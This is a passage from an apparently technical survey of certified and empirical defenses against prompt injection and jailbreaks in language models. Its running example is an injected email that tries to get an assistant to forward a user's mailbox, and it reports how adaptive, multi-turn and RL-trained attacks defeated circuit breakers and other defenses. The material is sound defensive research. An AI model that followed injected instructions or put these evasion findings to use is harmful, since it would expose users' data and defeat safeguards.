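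A contracting model can avoid this growth if the certificate limits the change per token instead of the total energy. If each token moves by at most 1, the value in the memory cell that keeps half of its old value shifts by less than 2 in total, however long the email is. The L2 gain of 2 alone would allow a shift of 2 × √400 = 40 after 400 tokens. If the cell's final value were the gap between "do not forward" and "forward", a margin of 2.0 would be enough to keep any such change from flipping the decision.

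The cell would also have lost the user's request, which came before the email. After 400 tokens, the request's influence has shrunk to 0.5⁴⁰⁰ of its original size, or about 4 × 10⁻¹²¹. Massai and colleagues start training with eigenvalues close to 1 so that early inputs do not fade too quickly. A cell that keeps 99% of its value at each step still has 1.8% of the request's influence after 400 tokens, but the email can now shift the cell's value by up to 98. Reducing the weight on all inputs shrinks the request's influence and the email's by the same proportion. If the cell keeps any share below 100%, 400 tokens of email can together outweigh any one equally large token of the earlier request by more than 400 to 1.

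Putting the request after the email reverses this advantage. If the cell keeps half of its value at each token and the request is 20 tokens long, the email can shift the final state by at most 0.000002, but the cell has also lost the text the user wanted it to summarize.

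## Certificates from random noise, erased text and majority votes

Gain limits, intervals and storage functions are computed from a model's weights, and they become loose as models grow. Other certificates use only the model's answers. A program runs the model several times on noisy, shortened or separated versions of the input, then combines the answers so that an attacker has to change many of them to change the outcome. This works for models of any size, but it doesn't limit the hidden states of a single run, and most of these certificates cover only a few tokens or depend on an assumption about the attack.

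### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier *f* into a new classifier *g*. To classify an input *x*, the program adds Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve with standard deviation σ) to every coordinate and runs *f*. It repeats this many times, and *g* returns the answer that *f* gives most often. Suppose *f* gives its top answer with probability at least p_A and any other answer with probability at most p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that *g* then gives the same answer everywhere within the Euclidean distance

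R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the certified radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. In the email example, this radius covers swapping one token, a change of length 1, but not swapping two, a change of length 1.41.

The proof uses the overlap between two clouds of noise. Noisy copies of *x* and of a nearby input are largely the same vectors, so no function can treat the two groups very differently. The worst possible *f* has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the input by a distance *r*, the top answer's probability under that *f* falls to

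Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

In the example, a move of 1 can lower the probability from 99% to 63%, and a move of 1.16 can lower it to 50%. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula is tight, meaning that for any move longer than the formula's limit, some classifier with the same probabilities would switch its answer.

This argument does not depend on the gain of *f*. Smoothing creates a Lipschitz bound even if the network has none, because Φ⁻¹ of the top answer's probability has a gain of at most 1/σ. But this bound limits only the averaged output, so an attacker can still move the hidden state of each run as far as the network allows. The email assistant would be protected only if it acted on the vote, and a tool call taken from a single run would have no certificate.

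The table gives the original results for ImageNet, measured on 500 test images.

| Radius | Noise σ | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Smoothing achieved this with ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters. LipNeXt, with two billion, certified 22.4% at radius 1.0.

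Certifying a radius takes a lot of computing time. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the program has to estimate it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds and left a 0.1% chance that the certified radius was wrong. For a language model that needs one second per run, the same procedure would take 28 hours. Choosing an answer without calculating a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the program abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can also cause abstentions deliberately.

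Repeated attempts would make a 0.1% error probability dangerous, but that probability is easy to reduce. If all 100,000 copies agree, the program can certify a radius of up to about 3.8σ at a 0.1% error probability, and still 3.5σ at one in a billion. For text, the noise itself is a much bigger problem than the error probability.

### Why text needs other kinds of change

Gaussian noise suits images because a slightly noisy photograph is still a photograph, but adding noise to a token's embedding produces a vector that corresponds to no token. A model can still process such vectors, but the noise must be large enough for the certificate to cover realistic changes. Rewriting all 400 tokens of the email is a perturbation of length 20, which requires σ to be at least 5.3. If two tokens are a distance of 1 apart, the standard deviation of the noise along the line between them is more than five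 times the gap, so the model can barely distinguish one word from another.

Injected text also usually adds words instead of slightly altering existing ones. An email of 401 tokens has no Euclidean distance from one of 400, because the two inputs have different numbers of coordinates. Padding the shorter email would not help much, because an insertion also shifts everything after it. The changes don't need to be small, either. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that someone attacking a language model does not need to make the alteration imperceptible.

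Random masking fits text better. Suppose the program hides all but 40 randomly chosen tokens of the 400-token email, asks the model for a decision, and repeats this many times. If the attacker has replaced *r* tokens, the chance that a sample contains none of them is

C(400 − r, 40) / C(400, 40)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For *r* = 6 this is 53%, so the attacker can change at most 47% of the votes. A decision that wins at least 97.2% of the votes on the reference email therefore keeps its majority. For *r* = 7 the attacker can reach more than half of the votes and no certificate is possible. If the program shows the model only four tokens at a time, it can cover about 60 replaced tokens, but few decisions can be made sensibly from four words. Insertions again fall outside the guarantee.

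### SmoothLLM and fragile attack strings

The best-known text certificates defend against jailbreaks, where the person typing the request is the attacker. Many automated jailbreaks append a string of apparent nonsense to a harmful request. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that changing 10% of the characters in these strings often makes them useless. Their defense makes *N* copies of the prompt, randomly changes a share *q* of the characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. A separate check classifies each response as jailbroken or not, and SmoothLLM returns one of the responses from the majority group.

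The certificate assumes that the attack string is *k*-unstable, which means that it fails whenever at least *k* of its characters differ from the original and works otherwise. Let the prompt have *m* characters, of which *m_S* belong to the attack string, and let the defense change *M* of them. Ignoring the small chance that a character is replaced by itself, the probability that one copy defeats the attack is

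α = Σ_{i ≥ k} C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)

(The published formula has *M* in place of *m_S* in the first factor. This must be a misprint, because the probabilities would not add up to one.) The vote succeeds if at least half of the copies defeat the attack, which has probability

Σ_{t ≥ N/2} C(N, t) · αᵗ (1 − α)^(N−t)

The average attacked prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the attack string. With *q* = 10%, the defense changes 16 characters, about nine of which fall in the string. The formulas then give these results:

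| Changes needed to break the attack (*k*) | One copy succeeds | Vote over 11 copies succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.2% | over 99.99% |
| 8 | 79% | 99% |
| 12 | 9.5% | 0.02% |

Voting amplifies the more likely outcome, so it makes the defense worse once an attack still works under typical noise. If *k* exceeds 16, the defense never works.

In experiments with swapped characters, using more than six copies cut one automated attack's success rate to below 1%, from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Against PAIR, in which another language model writes fluent jailbreak prompts, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. The defense requires *N* model runs per request, typically up to 20, and reduces accuracy. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

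Unlike the Gaussian smoothing certificate, this one depends on a property of the attack, which the attacker chooses. *k*-instability is plausible for strings that a search algorithm has tuned character by character, but an email that asks the assistant to forward the mailbox would still be readable with 10% of its letters changed. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) audited several such defenses and concluded that their formal guarantees hold only under conditions that fluent attacks do not meet.

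### Allowing the assumption to fail

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested *k*-instability on Llama 2 and Vicuna, each with 7 billion parameters. The success rate of attacks did not drop to zero after some number of changed characters. It decayed exponentially and then leveled off. For one attack on Llama 2 with swapped characters, the fitted curve was

0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

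so about 1.3% of attempts would still succeed after any number of changes.

They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one. An attack string is (*k*, ε)-unstable if it succeeds with probability at most ε once at least *k* of its characters have changed. The formula for α, multiplied by 1 − ε, then gives a lower bound on α. In their worked example, an organization accepts ε = 0.05, and the fitted curve falls below 5% at *k* = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character attack string and 24 changes, α is then at least 0.93. They recommend ten copies to reach a 95% chance of a successful defense, but by their formula three copies would give 98.6% and ten would give more than 99.99%.

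These figures are too optimistic because the certificate requires ε to hold for the particular string the attacker sends, while the fitted curve describes success rates over many strings. Suppose that 95% of strings always fail after six changes and the other 5% always succeed. The average success rate is 5%, as required, but no number of votes would stop the strings that always succeed, and an attacker can search for them. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's threat model excludes attackers who adapt to the votes, and they caution that their fitted curves may not carry over to other attacks and models.

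### Certificates against random changes

Some certificates do not involve an attacker. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) consider accidental variation in prompts, such as typos, stray markup and different formatting. They certify that a model will answer an example correctly under random changes of a given kind, with a permitted failure rate that they set at 10%.

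Random changes are much easier to bound than adversarial ones. Suppose a score is the sum of 400 numbers, and each can move up or down by 0.1. If the directions are random, the movements mostly cancel and the total typically shifts by about 2. An attacker who chooses every direction can shift it by 40. With a margin of 10, random changes would flip the decision less than once in a million cases, while the attacker could flip it every time.

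Zhou and colleagues also found that noise can shift a model's average output as well as scatter its outputs. For example, ReLU returns 0 for an input of 0, but if noise moves the input to −1 or 1 with equal probability, the average output is 0.5. Subtracting an estimate of this shift from the model's scores makes more examples certifiable. Across three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average certified share of examples ranged from 8% to 32% before the correction and from 14% to 64% after it, depending on the model and the type of change. The correction usually caused some loss of accuracy on unaltered prompts. The certificate needs no repeated runs when the model is in use.

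These results are useful for reliability, but they do not transfer to prompt injection. If up to 10% of the variants may fail, a sender can look for one that does. Zhou and colleagues also contrast their guarantee for typical changes with smoothing's guarantee for the worst case.

### Erasing text until the attack is gone

Erase-and-check, introduced by Kumar and colleagues, assumes a limit on how many tokens an attacker adds, but nothing about how those tokens work. A safety filter examines the prompt and every version of it with up to *d* tokens removed, and the method rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the filter recognizes a harmful request *P* and an attacker disguises it by appending at most *d* tokens, one of the shortened versions is exactly *P*, so the method is certain to reject the disguised prompt.

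The certified detection rate is the filter's detection rate on undisguised harmful prompts. With Llama 2 as the filter, it was 92% on 520 prompts. With DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier trained for the task, it was 100%, but on only 120 test prompts, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.5%. Neither rate falls as *d* grows, but the filter has to examine more versions of the prompt. The number also depends on where the attacker may put the added tokens. The table gives approximate numbers for a 400-token input with up to 20 added tokens.

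| Position of the added tokens | Growth in checks | Checks for n = 400, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 20 |
| One block anywhere | n · d | 8,000 |
| Two blocks anywhere, up to 20 tokens each | (n · d)² | up to 64 million |
| Scattered individually | nᵈ | about 3 × 10³³ |

In tests with scattered tokens and the small filter, each short prompt took 0.01 seconds with no erasures, 0.32 seconds to cover two tokens, 4.6 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six. Covering six scattered tokens in a 400-token email would take about 5.5 trillion checks.

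Each extra check can also reject a harmless prompt by mistake. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, Llama 2 still accepted 97% of safe prompts, but its accuracy fell faster when the erased block could be anywhere in the prompt. The trained filter did better, partly because its training data included shortened versions of safe prompts. Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the shortened versions, which caught more than 90% of attacks in under 0.03 seconds per prompt but loses the guarantee.

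The guarantee ensures that a harmful prompt stays flagged, but not that a safe one stays accepted. That is reasonable for jailbreaks, since few people want their harmless requests refused. It fits prompt injection less well, because the proof starts from a harmful text that the filter already recognizes and limits what the attacker may add to it. The sender of an email can write the whole message from scratch, so erasing tokens may not recover any text the filter recognizes. Even if the email contains an obvious instruction, 380 tokens of ordinary text may surround it, far more than the erasure limit.

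### Voting over separate documents

A certificate based on voting can cover attacks of any length if the attacker controls only some of the voters. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search engine finds relevant passages and the model answers from them. Normally the model reads all the passages together, so one malicious passage can influence how it treats the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which runs the model separately on each passage and then combines the answers.

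For multiple-choice questions, the certificate comes from counting votes. Suppose the search returns ten pages, one of them malicious, and five of the nine honest pages lead to answer A, three to B and one to C. The malicious page can raise B to four votes at most, so A wins whatever that page contains. In general, the winner among the honest pages has to lead by more than the number of malicious pages. If the honest pages had split five to four, the attacker could force a tie and the certificate would fail.

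Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" are the same answer. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each separate answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and asks the model to write a final answer from them alone. Suppose the threshold is three and one page is malicious. A keyword that appears in at least three of the honest answers is always kept, and one that appears in fewer than two is always dropped. The attacker can therefore only affect whether keywords that appear in exactly two honest answers are kept. To certify an answer, the program tries every combination of these keywords and takes the worst result, but it gives up if there are more than 15 of them.

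Another version works token by token, adding up the next-token probabilities from all the passages. Each probability lies between 0 and 1, so one malicious page can change the gap between two tokens' totals by at most 1. This limits the page's influence much as a gain limit does, but it applies to the model's outputs and holds for any text on the page.

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly with no attack. It certified the correct answer to 38% of the questions against one malicious page out of ten. The ordinary system answered 69% correctly and had no certificates. Actual attacks, including prompt injection, succeeded about 10% of the time, down from more than 90% without the defense. RobustRAG needs one model run per passage, plus a final run in the keyword version. It also loses answers that depend on combining several passages. Grouping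 passages helps but leaves fewer votes. Ten pages in groups of three give only four votes, and one malicious page corrupts one of them.

No method of this kind can work if malicious passages match or outnumber the useful honest ones. Later systems share this limit or have others. *PRA-RAG* (2026) bounds how far corrupted passages can shift the meaning of the combined result, but it is designed to counter false information, not prompt injection. *RAGSentinel* (2026) passes the retrieved documents through a separate encoder model and discards those whose hidden states are outliers. Its guarantee requires an honest majority, and the method assumes the attacker has no access to the encoder.

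### Votes that authorize an action

*Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to actions such as paying an invoice. The user's request fixes the type of action and the transaction before the model reads any untrusted text. The model then reads each source separately, for example the purchase order, the invoice and the bank's reply, and a program outside the model compares the values it extracts for the payee, amount and account number.

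If *N* independent sources report a value and an attacker controls at most *k* of them, the true value has at least *N* − *k* votes. A false value has at most *k*. The program can therefore identify the true value whenever

N > 2k

Three sources are enough to recover the value if one is corrupted, and five are enough if two are. With fewer sources, the program can still require all of them to agree. It then never pays on a false value as long as one source is honest, but an attacker who controls a single source can block the payment.

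Counting sources correctly is the difficult part. A national sanctions list that copies a United Nations list adds no independent vote, because anyone who corrupts the original also corrupts the copy. Pandey and colleagues therefore calculate the smallest number of organizations an attacker would have to compromise to remove all the evidence for a value.

The method was evaluated with five sources, one containing an injection. Each model was tested on 54 attacked cases and 26 clean ones. An ordinary agent read all the sources together and acted on the model's own proposal.

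| Model | Followed the injection | Ordinary agent made a wrong payment | Certifier refused a clean case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 72% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The certifier made no wrong payment with any of the models. Fifty-four cases per model are too few to show that it never would, but the counting argument does not depend on how the model responds to an injection. The argument does assume that the model reads the honest sources correctly. Because one model reads them all, a systematic reading error could corrupt every vote at once. The argument also assumes that nobody can forge a source's identity.

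Independent evidence is also scarce. Of 70,966 people and organizations on sanctions lists, only about 15% appeared to have three or more independent sources, and about three-quarters had one. Among 450 software packages, 16% seemed to have three independent records of where their code came from, but none did, because two of the three records always depended on GitHub.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives machine-checked verdicts on 25 example agents that commit to a plan before reading untrusted text. Its proofs do not rely on votes or noise.

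The email assistant's only source is the email, and the sender controls all of it. Pandey and colleagues proved that no certifier can safely act on a value from a single source that might be corrupted. An honest email and a forged one can contain the same words, so any rule that accepts the honest one also accepts the forgery. The certifier therefore needs evidence that the attacker cannot alter. That could be a list of approved accounts for a payment, but for forwarding a mailbox it would have to be permission from the user.

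## Clipping activations and training against internal perturbations

Taking a vote over many runs does not protect the hidden states within each run. Other methods act on those states directly, by clipping them while the model runs or by training the model to behave well when they are disturbed. Capping every activation provably limits how far any input can move the internal state, but the limit is too large to be useful. Newer methods have lowered attack success rates on language models, some of them substantially, but they do not prove that any attack will fail.

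### A ceiling on every activation

ReLU has no upper limit, so a disturbance can grow as it passes from layer to layer. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed defending image classifiers with a bounded ReLU, which also cuts off everything above a chosen ceiling *t*:

f(x) = min(max(x, 0), t)

Each unit's output then lies between 0 and *t*, so no change of input can move it by more than *t*. The output of a layer with *n* such units can move by a distance of at most

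t√n

With 4,096 units and a ceiling of 1, the limit is 64. It holds for any two inputs, whatever the weights of the earlier layers. It would therefore cover a completely rewritten email, which no certified radius for a language model has done.

The limit on the decision is much less useful. Suppose the email assistant's margin is a constant plus a weighted sum of these 4,096 outputs, with weights *w_i*. The margin can then change by at most *t* Σ|w_i|. If each weight has size 0.02 and the ceiling is 1, this limit is about 82, far more than the margin of 2.0. Lowering the ceiling to 0.02 would reduce the limit to 1.6 and protect the mailbox from every possible email. But the user could then never have the mailbox forwarded, because their own request couldn't move the margin by more than 1.6 either. A ceiling could block malicious emails and still allow the user's request only if the model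 treated text differently according to who wrote it, as some limits on attention do.

Zantedeschi and colleagues warn that a very low ceiling on activations stops information from getting through the network. With a ceiling of 1, they report no loss of accuracy on unaltered images, but the results under attack were mixed. On handwritten digits under a simple attack, the ceiling raised one network's accuracy from 73.9% to 87.7% but lowered accuracy from 61.9% to 58.5% in another network, which had a residual connection. In networks that had also trained on noisy images, the ceiling lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 images carrying attacks made for a different network.

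The defense gave almost no benefit against a stronger attack. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, rebuilt it and fooled it on every image. The activation ceiling alone increased the average distance to a successful attack from 2.04 to 2.14 on digits and from 0.56 to 0.58 on CIFAR-10. The theoretical limit was still correct, but the attacks succeeded with much less movement than it allowed.

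### Why direction matters more than size

Suppose the margin is a constant plus *w* · *h*, the dot product of a weight vector and the final hidden state. If *h* changes by Δ, the margin changes by *w* · Δ. When *w* has length 1, a change of length 2 directly opposite to *w* reduces a margin of 2.0 to zero, while a change of length 200 at right angles to *w* has no effect. A limit on length alone therefore has to be set for the worst direction. In earlier layers, the directions that reduce the margin are harder to identify, because later layers can turn a change in one direction into a change in another.

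Comparing average hidden states can still reveal some directions that control behavior. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models answer the same questions both normally and while playing 275 characters, such as a ghost or a consultant. They averaged the hidden states in each case and subtracted the character average from the normal average to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. Pushing hidden states along this direction makes a model more likely to stay in its usual role as a helpful assistant, and pushing them the opposite way makes it more likely to adopt a different persona.

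Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured the effect on Qwen3-32B in nine languages. Under a jailbreak that told the model to play a harmful character, it gave clear help with 51% of harmful requests. A push toward the assistant end of the axis reduced this to 23%, while a somewhat smaller push in the opposite direction raised it to 58%. A limit on the length of a push would restrict both almost equally, even though they had opposite effects.

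Even a well-chosen direction is an imperfect measure of danger. Lu and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52) between a model's position on the axis and how often it answered a harmful request in the next turn. Models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, though the two roles lie about equally far from the normal assistant.

### Activation capping

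Lu and colleagues used the axis for a defense called activation capping. Let *v* be the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ a threshold. At selected layers, the program replaces each hidden state *h* with

h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

The program raises *h* · *v* to exactly τ if it is below τ, and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. With *v* = (1, 0) and τ = 2, the state (0.5, 7) becomes (2, 7), while (3, 7) stays as it is. Despite its name, the cap is a floor under one coordinate and does not limit the others, so (0.5, 700) becomes (2, 700). Capping never increases the distance between two hidden states, but it does not reduce differences at right angles to the axis.

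Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the values measured in 912,000 responses, which is close to the average for normal behavior. Capping worked best at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 combinations of a jailbreak and a harmful question, it reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The prompts were fixed in advance and not tailored to defeat the cap. They also chose the layers and threshold based on results from these same tests, so the reduction may be slightly overstated.

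The formula guarantees that the hidden state stays above the floor at each capped layer, whatever the input. Nobody has proved that this leads to safe behavior, and the other 40% of harmful responses show that it often does not.

The floor also depends on language. Yoo and colleagues extracted an axis for each of 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English axis (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. A push of length 10 along the Swahili axis therefore moves the activation only 3.8 along the English one. Capping with a threshold calibrated in English would alter the model's average normal state in all 30 other languages, generally more in those with less text online.

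A more basic problem for the email assistant is that an injected instruction can look like ordinary office work, and a model can follow it without leaving its normal role.

### Training against the worst internal change

Latent adversarial training disturbs the hidden states on purpose during training. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split a model into a first part *f*, which turns a prompt *x* into hidden states, and a second part *g*, which turns those states into an answer. Each round of training has two steps:

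1. Find a perturbation δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, that makes *g*(*f*(*x*) + δ) as likely as possible to give a chosen harmful answer.
2. Adjust the model's weights so that *g*(*f*(*x*) + δ) gives a refusal instead.

The first step uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves δ in the direction that most favors the harmful answer and shrinks it back to length ε whenever it becomes longer. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers at once, each with its own limit, but only at prompt positions. They also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve the model's abilities.

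The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The last column gives the rates when perturbations of both the hidden states and the input embeddings are added to ordinary refusal training.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompts written by another model (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
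| Answer already begun by the attacker | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Optimized tokens (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Optimized suffix (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus an optimized suffix | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that the method is hard to tune and that they tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

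Training against perturbations in a ball of fixed radius does not produce a certificate, because gradient descent finds a strong perturbation but may miss the worst one, and the model trains on a limited set of prompts. Even a guarantee for the whole ball would apply only to texts whose hidden states stay inside it. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the radius ε by comparing results for several values, not by calculating how far a text can move the hidden states. That calculation would need a useful gain or interval bound, which is still lacking for large language models.

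### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers make a model's internal processing go off course when it starts to produce something harmful. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained a copy of a model on two sets of text, one harmful and one harmless. On harmful text, the training penalizes any positive cosine similarity between the copy's hidden state *h′* and the original model's state *h*:

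max(0, h · h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖))

On harmless text, it penalizes the distance ‖*h* − *h′*‖, so that normal behavior changes little. Training starts with all the weight on the first penalty and gradually shifts half of that weight to the second.

The first penalty depends only on direction. If the original state is (3, 4), a new state of (6, 8) gets the full penalty of 1 because it points the same way. A new state of (−8, 6) is as long as (6, 8) but gets no penalty because it is perpendicular to the original. The method doesn't limit length, and Zou and colleagues observed that hidden states often became much longer after a circuit breaker activated. Limiting their length could therefore interfere with the defense.

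Llama 3's average rate of harmful answers across ten test settings fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, while its scores on two general benchmarks fell by less than 1%. A version for agents was tested on 100 requests for harmful tool calls, in areas such as fraud and cybercrime. Even when the attacker forced the response to begin with the name of a tool, the agent complied at least 83% less often than before.

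These requests were harmful no matter who made them. Zou and colleagues state that their method targets content a model should never produce. The assistant's forwarding tool does not fit that description, because forwarding the mailbox is correct if the user asks for it and an attack only if the sender does. Training the model to break down whenever it prepares to forward mail would block the user's legitimate requests along with the attacks.

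### What stronger attackers found

In the original tests of circuit breakers on Llama 3, attacks that adjusted the input embeddings directly succeeded 9.6% of the time. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reached 100% after a few simple changes to the attack, with no limit on how far the embeddings could move. Ordinary users cannot edit embeddings, but text attacks also succeeded.

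Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced testers to hold conversations with the defended models. With circuit breakers, the testers got harmful answers in 51.7% of cases, compared with 8.3% for six automated attacks combined. With latent adversarial training, the rates were 75.4% and 10.0%. The automated attacks had only one turn, and circuit breakers were designed for single-turn use, so the comparison is not entirely even. But real attackers can continue a conversation, and a successful attack took the testers only 14 to 17 minutes on average.

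In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) later trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for success, and its attacks defeated circuit breakers in 100% of cases. They tested 12 defenses of various kinds and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. In their view, adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness only when it searches for new perturbations throughout training, and only against the kind it searches for. Latent adversarial training searches for internal perturbations, which may explain why it did poorly against humans attacking through conversation.

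Activation consistency training, a more recent method, has held up better against this type of attacker. It teaches a model to keep its hidden states similar whether or not an attack is wrapped around a request. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports results for five open models against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker's success rate fell from between 88% and 100% to 0% on two models, 1% on a third, and 14% and 33% on the other two. Training for consistent answers instead left rates of 1% to 57%. The 0% results are compatible with a true rate of up to 4%.

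### How much output an attacker can dictate

Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, asked how much of a model's output an attacker could control by editing activations directly. If the attacker controls the activations at *a* token positions, the longest output they can dictate is about

t_max = κa

tokens, where κ is a constant for each model. For a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, control of one position was enough for about 124 output tokens, two positions for 262, four for 510 and eight for 910.

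To measure this, Fort filled the context with random tokens and chose a random sequence as the target. Fort then used an optimizer to adjust the vectors at the first *a* positions, just after the embedding layer, over 300 steps to make the target more likely. Fort repeated this for targets of one to more than 1,000 tokens and recorded the share of target tokens the model predicted correctly. t_max is the target length at which a fitted curve for this share drops to 50%, so an attacker at that length gets only about half of the tokens right.

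Fort then converted the result into bits. An activation vector of *d* numbers, stored with 16 bits each, gives the attacker 16*d* bits to set. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of size *V* takes log₂ *V* bits, about 15.6 for these models. The number of input bits needed to control one output bit is therefore

χ = 16d / (κ log₂ V)

| Model | Numbers per vector (*d*) | Output tokens per position (κ) | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
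|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 512 | 24 | 21.7 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 768 | 36 | 21.7 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 1,024 | 70 | 15.0 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128 | 16.3 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 105 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1, 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 43 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5, 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories, 33 million | 768 | 27 | 28.9 |

Fort estimates that controlling one output bit takes roughly 16 to 25 input bits. This fits the Pythia family well, but for the other three models the number was between 27 and 49. The estimate also depends on counting all 16 bits of every number. If only eight of them affect the model, the true ratio of input bits to output bits is half as high.

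The bits measure how many options the attacker has, not the energy of the perturbation. In one example, Fort changed 25 of the 1,024 coordinates at a single token, and the model completed "1 + 2 =" with "turtle". The published changes have a combined length of about 18 and an energy of about 315. Fort did not limit the size of the perturbations, so the example shows only that control over a few coordinates can be enough, not that a small change can be.

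Most attackers can choose only tokens, although images and some retrieved documents enter certain models directly as vectors. On the smallest Pythia model, Fort searched for replacement tokens one position at a time and needed about eight input tokens to control one output token. At that rate, an attacker could use a 400-token email to control about 48 output tokens, enough for a tool's name and an address. Controlling a yes-or-no decision would take about eight bits of input, roughly half of what a single token carries. The email assistant would presumably run on a much larger model with some training against attacks, which Fort expects would change the rate.

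The scaling law is an empirical regularity, not an upper limit on what an attacker can do, even though the term "upper-bound scaling laws" appears in Fort's abstract and controlling activations is more powerful than controlling tokens. Each measurement records how far one optimizer got in 300 steps, and a better search could only increase κ.

The law suggests that an attacker loses little when a defense blocks one direction. Fort found that an attacker who controls only a fraction of the numbers in each vector can dictate the same fraction of the tokens they could otherwise control. Blocking one of the 2,048 dimensions in the 1.4-billion-parameter model would therefore reduce the number of tokens the attacker can control from 128 to about 127.94. But Fort chose the available dimensions at random, so blocking a direction known to control behavior, as activation capping partly does, may reduce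 the attacker's control more.

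## Limiting the attention that untrusted tokens receive

Clipping activations restricts the user as much as the attacker because the same ceiling applies to all text. Limits on attention can treat the two differently. In a standard transformer, tokens influence one another only through attention, and the application usually knows which tokens came from the user and which came from a web page or an email. It can label each token with its source, and the model can then give less attention to tokens labelled untrusted. This limit holds however the text is worded, but a limit strict enough to stop an injected instruction also keeps the model from reading the rest of the document.

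### How a penalty limits the untrusted share

Take a position after the email, where the model makes its decision. The attention output there is a weighted sum of value vectors, which splits into two parts:

output = Σ_trusted a_j v_j + Σ_untrusted a_j v_j

Let *s_j* be the raw score of token *j*, before the softmax. Suppose the model subtracts a penalty δ from the score of every untrusted token. The weights in the two parts are then in proportion to

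T = Σ_trusted exp(s_j) and U = Σ_untrusted exp(s_j − δ)

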